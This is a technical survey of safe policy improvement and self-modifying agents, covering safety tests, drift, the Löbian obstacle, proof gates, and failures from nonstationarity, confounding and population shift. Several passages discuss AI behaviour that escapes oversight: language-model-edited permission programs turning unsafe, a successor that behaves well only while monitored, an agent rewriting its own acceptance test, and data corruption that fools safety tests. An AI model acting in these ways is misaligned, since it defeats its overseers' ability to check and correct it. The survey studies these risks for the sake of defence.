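Daedalus compares every candidate with the same ρ₋, usually the estimated performance of the initial policy. If ρ₋ is 0.74 and the current policy has improved to 0.90, a candidate at 0.75 still meets the formal standard, although it is much worse than the current policy. Thomas notes that the user could instead raise ρ₋ after each improvement.

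If each candidate is compared only with its predecessor, small losses can add up. With a test that permits a loss of up to 0.02 per round, performance could fall from 0.74 to 0.54 over ten rounds without any test making an error. The same applies to SPIBB, which guarantees a loss of at most ζ relative to its baseline. If each new policy becomes the next baseline, the total loss after k rounds is only guaranteed to be at most kζ.

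Even when no loss is permitted, a policy accepted by mistake lowers the standard for later candidates if they are compared only with the current policy. Comparing them with a fixed baseline prevents this. The clinic can therefore require a candidate to pass both comparisons, each at δ. It doesn't have to divide δ between them, because a candidate that is worse than either policy can pass only if the comparison with that policy is wrong.

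In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used PPO to propose driving policies and the bootstrap to compute a lower bound on each one's performance. Their planner adopts a candidate only if its bound exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy, so the threshold changes as new policies are adopted. The planner uses a fixed set of hand-written driving rules unless the learned policy outperforms them. Its return was 44.7% higher than ordinary PPO's when another car suddenly cut in, 108.2% higher in emergency braking, and 64.4% higher in everyday cruising.

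Hu and colleagues call this "monotonic performance enhancement". But each update is only probably an improvement, because a bootstrap bound is approximate and the estimate for the current policy may be too low. The more updates there are, the less likely it is that all of them are improvements.

### Screening policies written by a language model

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write inventory policies, short programs that set how much stock to order. Demand changes, so the system chooses a policy again at regular intervals. It can replay recent demand to calculate what any policy would have cost, including policies that nobody used.

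At each update, a manager may choose one of several standard policies as the reference. The system compares the current policy and the other standard policies with this reference, then starts from the best one that passes, or from the reference if none does. The language model then writes up to a fixed number of new policies, one at a time, and the system screens them using confidence intervals. Even the current policy must pass the comparison with the reference to be the starting point, which protects against drift as long as the reference remains a good standard.

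In experiments, InvEvolve had win rates of 83% on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data against five standard policies. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of finding a policy that is both safe and better. The proof assumes that results on past demand carry over to future demand, that the search covers enough good policies, and that the confidence intervals remain valid during an adaptive search. An ordinary 95% interval does not remain valid in such a search unless the system corrects for the number of policies it screens on the same data.

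### When every candidate fails

If all the new candidates fail, most of these systems keep the current policy. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a mistake when the current policy is itself unsafe. In its experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote small permission-checking programs, usually to make them more efficient. Each history began with a correct program, the *founder*. In every generation, the language model proposed two new versions, and a set of tests determined which programs were eligible to run.

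Zhang and colleagues compared two fallback rules, keeping the current program and returning to the founder, starting from 42 programs that had become unsafe. They gave both rules the same current program, proposals and test results. The current program and both proposals failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the founder restored safety. In a larger comparison of 432 sets of candidates, keeping the current program was safe 96.8% of the time and returning to the founder was safe 100% of the time.

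Repeated runs expose a weakness in the convention that No Solution Found never counts as a failure. In the first round, keeping the old calculator leaves the patient no worse off. By the tenth round, the calculator in use may be one that passed an earlier test by mistake. New data may show that it is harmful, but the patient will keep using it if every replacement fails the test.

The founder was also a better starting point for repairs. Zhang and colleagues let the three models that had produced the 42 failures edit either the current program or the founder for six generations. Editing the current program left 14 of the 42 histories unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the founder. The size of the difference varied between models.

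But a founder can become unsafe too. In another experiment, the researchers introduced a new way to withdraw permission after the programs had passed every initial test. Some programs had saved money by storing the result of an earlier permission check, so they kept acting after permission was withdrawn. When the system ranked programs by their old test scores, it was still selecting an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 of 48 histories, although the archive in each of those 22 also contained a correct one. When it ranked the same programs by current tests, it selected a correct program in all 48 histories, though 6 of these failed on a separate set of tests.

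The founder programs remained correct because they checked permission at every request. When a different change in the rules made every stored program incorrect, the only safe option was to pause until a new program passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour returning to an earlier program that passes the *current* tests. In their main study, the final programs under this rule were correct and cost on average more than 43% less to run than the founder, excluding the cost of testing.

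### Trusting a more capable successor

In all these systems, the test is outside the policy, and the policy cannot change it. An agent that rewrites its own code might also rewrite the test that determines which changes are acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed much of the theory of such agents.

An agent cannot approve a more capable successor by predicting everything it will do, because an agent that could predict all of this would already be as capable. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that calls this the *Vingean principle*, and reasoning about a successor under this limitation *Vingean reflection*. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe it would try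 to win because they understood how it searched for moves.

A safety test also lets someone approve a policy without predicting each action. But the test relies on observed returns, while the agent in this theory relies on a proof about its successor's design. Fallenstein and Soares use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, though they doubt that real agents will base all their behaviour on proofs.

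*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that works much like a candidate-and-test algorithm. The agent has a fallback action for every observation, and an untrusted component suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, even a malicious component cannot lower the agent's expected utility below the fallback's.

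### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a new version that works the same way and has an equally good fallback. The agent cannot list the new version's future actions, so it reasons from the design:

1. In every situation, the new version will either take its fallback action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good.
2. If there is such a proof, the chosen action really is at least as good.
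3. The new version will therefore always do at least as well as its fallback.

The difficulty is in step 2. If both versions use the same proof system T, then T has to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every statement φ that the new version might rely on. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this for a given φ only if it already proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then φ." If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and from these two it proves φ. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". Now suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two gives "if T proves S, then φ", which is S. T therefore proves S and, by the first step, φ.

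A system that trusted all its own proofs would thus prove every statement, including 0 = 1. It would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent would accept any suggestion. If the agent instead uses ordinary mathematics, it cannot justify step 2 and so cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, using agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles.

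Fallenstein and Soares give an example of an agent that trusts its later versions too much. The agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary mathematics cannot trust its next version in this way, so it presses the button immediately.

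This *procrastination paradox* resembles drift. Each version passes because of what the next one is supposed to do, and no version has to meet a fixed standard.

### Partial solutions

One solution from the tiling-agents work is a series of proof systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can approve no more. Similarly, a clinic that has divided its allowed error among a fixed number of rounds has none left after the last round.

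Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite series of systems in which each trusts the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. Each system extends this trust only to statements that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". The agent can express its goal in this form if utility at each moment is computable and later utility counts for less and less.

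The comparison with error budgets is limited because the Löbian obstacle does not depend on δ, and more data would not remove it. A statistical test at δ = 0.05 may accept a bad policy, but a smaller δ makes that rarer. An inconsistent proof system is also a worse failure than a misleading log, because it can approve anything, whereas the log produces one wrong decision.

### How many changes would there be?

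In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubts that the problem deserves much attention. He argues that an AI system that estimates things as well as people do could evaluate a proposed successor like anything else, by estimating how good it would be for the successor to exist. Such a system would also judge a design's reliability as well as people do, so researchers could leave the problem to it. In his view, people trust their own reasoning as far as experience has shown it to be reliable, not because of an axiom, and an AI system could do the same.

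Christiano also expects far fewer changes than the "billions" sometimes mentioned. Ten changes that each make a system 30% more efficient would together make it more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the earlier design work would be obsolete. Developers could combine small changes into batches and let the previous version monitor the new one. The most worrying bugs change a system's goals while leaving its behaviour apparently normal, and Christiano considers these much less common than ordinary bugs.

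Soares and Fallenstein (2014) take the opposite view of delegation in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They chose to research Vingean reflection partly because they think this work is hard to delegate safely to AI systems. They consider it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is.

Each change needs much more confidence when there are many of them. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, ten changes need a δ of 0.005 each, while a billion need 0.00000000005. With Hoeffding's inequality, the smaller δ takes only about 4.5 times as much data per change. The test's assumptions are a larger problem, because nobody could be sure they were correct to one part in 20 billion. If Christiano is right about the number of changes, ordinary testing is much more plausible, provided it can detect a successor that behaves well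 only while its predecessor is monitoring it.

### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation and defines trust as a preference. An agent trusts another, possibly its own future self, if it would not choose to modify the other when given the opportunity. A property *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

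Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing any evidence. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. The proof is simple but of limited interest, because the agent makes all its decisions together and never has to trust a later self.

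In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice and cannot remember its first choice. It receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. The proof here therefore assumes that such problems do not arise. It also assumes that the agent expects its own future choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as preliminary sketches.

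Trust in this sense preserves an agent's properties, whatever they are. An agent with harmful goals could trust a successor with the same goals, just as a calculator can pass a check against its predecessor because both have the same faults. We therefore need separate evidence that the initial agent is safe.

### A small checker for every change

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes placing a *gate* between a system and changes to itself. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the proposal must come with evidence that a small, trusted checker can verify. This extends proof-carrying code to programs that modify themselves.

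Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and can change its own rules for running them. The gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is a *conservative extension*, which adds behaviour without altering what already worked. One accepted change lets a number be used as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

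Conservative extensions can be repeated without limit. If each change preserves everything that worked before it, then everything that worked at the start still works after a million changes. There is no δ to add up and no permitted loss that could cause drift.

The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because the same small checker examines every proof, so the system never has to rely on proofs that only its successor has checked. In Amin's example, the rules for accepting changes can also change, but only through another gate one level up. To replace the proof checker, the system would have to establish that everything the new checker accepts is true, and the obstacle would return.

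The guarantee covers only what the proof states. A conservative extension keeps old programs working, but its new behaviour could still be harmful. For an insulin calculator, facts about the patient's body have to come from data. Amin allows gates to accept other kinds of evidence, so a clinic could use a statistical test on fresh data as its gate. Errors would then add up with each change, and the clinic would have to keep the test and its remaining error budget where the calculator could not modify them.

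## Which assumptions carry these guarantees, and what happens when they fail?

The failure probability δ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample, not the chance that the environment has changed, the log is wrong, or the constraint measures the wrong thing. If one of these happens, a test at δ = 0.05 can fail much more than 5% of the time, and lowering δ may not help.

### A stationary environment

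Predictions about a policy that are based on past data rely on the environment being *stationary*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each result. Proofs and shields rely on the same assumption about their models. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues warned that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption is false, and noted that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

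A small change in risk can make a correctly computed bound false. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 independent days of data from a new calculator. The chance of hypoglycaemia is 0.4% in each hour, so a day passes without it with probability 0.996²⁴, or 90.8%. If the sample shows exactly this share, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 87% on that probability. The patient then takes up running, and the hourly risk rises to 0.8%. Only 82.5% of days are now free of hypoglycaemia, so the bound is false. A rise to 0.6% would also have been enough. With 10,000 days of old data, the bound would have been 89.6%, and a rise to 0.5% would have made it false.

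The clinic could notice the change if it keeps counting bad days. It should expect about 9 in the next 100 days if nothing has changed and about 18 if the hourly risk has doubled. If the hourly risk is 0.6%, it should expect about 13, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, give a general limit on how far such changes can add up. Suppose that from one episode to the next, no expected reward changes by more than ε_R, and the probabilities of the next states change by at most ε_P in total. A policy's performance then changes by at most

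γR_max · ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, moving half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another makes ε_P equal to 0.01. The formula then allows performance to change by up to 99 between consecutive episodes, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. The assumption that the environment changes slowly is therefore of very little use for predicting how a policy will perform.

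### Forecasting performance in a changing environment

Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's *performance* follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weights to estimate how a candidate would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the current policy's.

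They compared SPIN with an ordinary safety test on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. Both tests aimed to fail at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often each algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing safe one:

| Algorithm | No drift | Slow drift | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
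| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when the drift was slow. Faster drift made returns vary more, which widened the test's margins, so the old policy stayed in place more often. Gradual change in a clinic's patients is therefore not a reason to dismiss the problem.

When nothing was changing, SPIN's extra caution reduced its average improvement over the safe policy to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. With slow drift, SPIN's improvement was 0.28 and the ordinary test's was 0.12. In a diabetes simulator where insulin sensitivity drifted, the two had similar average gains, but the ordinary test produced some better policies and some that were worse than the doctor's.

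SPIN's confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. SPIN also assumes that performance never changes abruptly and that the policy's actions do not cause the environment's changes. A new medicine could change performance overnight, violating the first of these assumptions. Thomas lists a 2022 follow-up on environments whose changes depend on the actions taken.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticise an earlier trend-fitting method because frequent changes leave few data for each period and a curve fitted to the past may predict the future badly. Their estimator gives weight only to past moments that resemble the target, such as earlier Saturdays when the target is next Saturday. A fitted reward model then corrects for other differences between those Saturdays and the next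 one, and any error in how it models those differences remains as bias. The method is for one-step decisions. The theorems describe the estimate's bias and variance, so a safety test would still need a confidence bound.

Other recent work aims to help algorithms learn faster as conditions change. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) measures how far and how sharply an environment drifts, and uses these measurements to help standard algorithms keep up with the changes in simulated control tasks.

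### Known action probabilities and overlap

Any method that reweights a log needs the old policy's action probabilities, and SPIBB needs them in order to copy the baseline. In the earlier example with two pairs of settings, the old policy chose B on 20% of days and the new policy's true expected return was 0.82. If the clinic wrongly believes that the old policy chose B on 15% of days, it will give B days a weight of 4 and A days a weight of 0.47, and its estimate will be 0.98.

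The average weight reveals this mistake, since it is 1.18 here and should be close to 1. The check is much less useful when the clinic estimates the probabilities from the same log, because the weights then average about 1 almost automatically. For records of human decisions, there may be no alternative to estimating them. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) warns that using estimated probabilities in methods designed for known ones can undermine those methods' properties. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) has an efficient estimator for this case, but it is unbiased only in the limit of infinite data. Chandak and colleagues expect estimated probabilities to make safety violations more common.

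The old policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one would take. Anyone who has both policies can check this. If the old policy never takes some of those actions, a lower bound on non-negative returns still holds, but the gap can hide harm, as explained earlier. Ensuring overlap before collecting the data is harder. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if nobody knows which policy they will later want to evaluate, every action needs some chance of appearing in the log, and choosing actions uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. A recommender system that did this would show people many things they don't want, and a clinic would give random doses of insulin, so the clinic has to settle on a narrow range of alternatives first.

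### Reasons that nobody recorded

*Confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both the action and its result. Suppose a patient exercises on half of all days, and the log does not record which. The patient uses the stronger settings, B, on 90% of rest days and 10% of exercise days, and the weaker settings, A, otherwise. The table shows the share of days without hypoglycaemia:

| Settings | Rest days | Exercise days | Average in the log | If used every day |
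|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| B | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 79% |

B looks better in the log because the patient avoided it when it was dangerous. With 1,000 days of data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95%-confidence lower bound of about 86% for a policy that always uses B, but the true figure is 79%. More data would raise the bound toward 94%.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore antibiotics, while also complicating the illness, so records may exaggerate the benefit of early antibiotics. When confounding affects every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If each action's true weight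 were 10% larger than the calculated one, the true weight of a 20-step trajectory would be 6.7 times the calculated weight.

Namkoong and colleagues get more useful results by assuming that confounding affects only one decision, such as the first choice about antibiotics, after which staff follow a protocol that uses recorded measurements. The user sets a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could influence that decision, and the method computes the worst performance consistent with the log and that limit. Raising the limit shows how much confounding it would take to overturn a conclusion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting more data to resolve the confounding if such an analysis gives a wide range of possible values. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds of this kind to learn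 policies, including one that must improve on the standard of care.

We cannot tell from the log alone whether there was confounding, but we may be able to rule it out if we know how the data were collected. If a program chose each action at random, using only recorded information, no unrecorded factor could have influenced the choice. The simulated insulin trial met this condition because the old policy drew its settings at random each morning.

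### Independent runs and heavy tails

Most of the confidence bounds require independent trajectories. If a patient's illnesses last about a week, bad days will cluster, and a plot of the log should show this. The clinic can then treat each week's average as one observation, which reduces 1,000 days to 143 observations and raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.039 to 0.102. If the days within each week tended to turn out alike, the original margin was much too small. The weekly version still assumes that one week doesn't affect the next.

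Like Daedalus2, SPIN reuses test data in later tests. Chandak and colleagues found that the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stationary environment.

The t-test and the bootstrap are also unreliable when a few trajectories dominate the log or harm is rare. A user can check for very large weights, but Thomas and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the error from assuming normality may be minor compared with the error from a changing environment.

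### Corrupted records

All the statistical methods also assume that the logged data are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured how much a worst-case attacker could affect a safety test by altering its data. Some Seldonian methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. Ozisik and Thomas designed a more robust algorithm and tested it on a grid world and a diabetes simulator.

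Ordinary faults, such as a meter that stores a reading in the wrong units, are less damaging on average than a deliberate attack, but the confidence level does not account for them either. A clinic can look for impossible values and compare the log with a second source, such as the pump's memory. These checks are less likely to find errors that look plausible.

### A different population

The mix of people a policy serves may also change after deployment. Suppose a hospital requires that at most 6% of days be bad. Its calculator causes a bad day 4% of the time for younger patients and 10% of the time for older ones. If 20% of the patients in the data are older, the average is 5.2% and the calculator meets the limit. If the share of older patients rises to 40%, the average becomes 6.4% and the calculator exceeds the limit, although it works as before for both groups.

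*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for classifiers with fairness constraints. The user gives its algorithms, called Shifty, the future proportions of each group or a range that contains them. The safety test reweights the data to match those proportions, or uses the worst case if the user gave a range. In the example, a hospital that expected between 20% and 40% older patients would have to plan for the worst case of 6.4%, so the calculator would fail the test.

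Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty and earlier algorithms on US census records and the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Under demographic shift, the earlier algorithms, including ones with high-confidence guarantees, sometimes returned unfair models more often than promised. Shifty did not, and with enough data its models were as accurate as the others. Real populations can change enough to make models less fair. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applied income classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states to data from 2018, and found that fairness violations could increase while accuracy fell.

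Giguere and colleagues reported that Shifty rarely returned No Solution Found, but *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports that it did so in up to 5 of 10 runs at some settings. The paper's comparison excludes those runs, so its figures for Shifty describe only the models it returned.

A hospital can easily compare the ages of its new patients with those in the data. Shifty also assumes that nothing changes *within* each age group, which is harder to verify. If the older patients who arrive later are frailer than those in the data, correcting the proportions won't be enough to preserve the guarantee.

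### A constraint that measures the right harm

All these guarantees, including formal proofs, cover only the harm that somebody chose to measure. Suppose a clinic limits the number of recorded hypoglycaemic episodes, but its sensor often loses contact at night. A policy that moves episodes from the afternoon to the night could pass the safety test while making the patient worse off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes the general problem, in which the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true reward. More observations of the same kind do not remove this bias.

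A constraint on a classifier's predictions can also fail to cover their later consequences. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the Seldonian constraint to those consequences instead. This requires historical data that connect predictions with what happened afterwards.

A clinic can check whether a constraint is missing something by looking at outcomes the constraint does not use, such as hospital admissions. If admissions rise while the recorded episodes fall, the constraint is probably wrong. In its meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper, NeurIPS (2020) suggested telling readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements, and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

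### Harm hidden by an average

Even a well-chosen measure can hide harm when one policy serves many people. Suppose a new calculator reduces the share of bad days from 8% to 6% across 1,000 patients. It might have reduced the share to 4% for 800 of them and raised it to 14% for the other 200. A test of the average would correctly accept this calculator. If the hospital knows which patients belong to the second group, it can set a separate constraint for that group.

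Often nobody knows which patients were harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines a person as harmed by an action if their outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. The *harm rate* is the probability of such harm among people in the same recorded state.

In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and reduces the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

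The method first estimates the harm rate for each recorded action and subtracts β times that rate from the outcome, where β expresses how much the user wants to avoid harm. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted data.

The first stage is difficult because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. With normally distributed outcomes, Li and colleagues use

harm rate = Φ((mean under reference − mean under new action) / σ)

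where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. This depends on the correlation ρ between the two outcomes, which the data cannot reveal. Suppose a new treatment raises the average outcome by 0.05, and outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of 0.1. The harm rate is 36% if ρ = 0, 13% if ρ = 0.9 and zero if ρ = 1. Even a perfect randomised trial of the two treatments could give the same results in all three cases. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying several values of ρ.

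They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of records each. The ranges in the table cover values of ρ from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned from outcomes alone | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |

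All the learned policies did better than historical treatment on both measures. Li and colleagues describe the outcomes of the harm-aware policies as comparable to those of the policy learned from outcomes alone, but at the two higher values of β they were 13% to 19% lower. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how serious the avoided harm is. The harm rate for the policy learned from outcomes alone is the same at every ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. The analysis therefore seems to have varied ρ only in training, so it is less informative about how much harm the policies might really cause.

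The definition compares outcomes at a single time step, so it counts a treatment as harmful if it makes a patient worse this month and better for years afterwards. The theorem limits the difference between the learned policy's harm and that of the best policy for the chosen β, but does not keep harm below a fixed level. It assumes no confounding, which Li and colleagues acknowledge cannot be verified from the observed data.

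### The guarantees compared

Most of these problems affect several kinds of guarantee, but each kind also has its own requirements. Shields, for example, need a correct model, and some learn that model while the agent is running. *RECREG* (2026) proves that the set of actions its shield treats as safe eventually becomes correct, but the proof doesn't cover the period before then. All the guarantees in the table assume that the user has chosen the right measure of harm, and none of them can ensure this.

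| Kind of guarantee | What it guarantees | What the probability is over | Main assumptions | Can the user check them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested procedure | The algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ | Data sets the algorithm might have received | Stationary environment, independent trajectories; for logs, known action probabilities, overlap and no confounding | Overlap, yes. Probabilities and confounding, if a program chose the actions. Stationarity, only by monitoring |
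| Constructed improvement | The new policy is at most a stated margin worse than the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ | Logs the baseline might have produced | Stationary environment with a finite list of states that contain everything relevant; enough examples of each changed action | The number of examples, yes. The completeness of the states, only partly |
| Conformal control | Average loss is at most α, plus a term for instability when the method adjusts a policy | Calibration data and the next case together | Exchangeable cases or exact importance weights; a known largest loss | The largest loss, usually. Exchangeability, only partly |
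| Fresh-sample certificate | One fixed policy has a failure rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | Test runs that might have occurred | Policy fixed before the test; independent runs under the conditions of use | The test's design, yes. Future conditions, no |
| Model-based proof | One policy's risk in the model is below a limit | Chance events in the model, and the log if the model comes from data | A model that is correct about everything affecting safety | The proof, yes. The model, only against observations |
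| Shield | The running system stays within a risk limit, whatever policy proposes the actions | Chance events in the shield's model, and the data if the shield learns it | A correct model; no way for the policy to bypass the shield | The shield's logic, yes. The model, only against observations |
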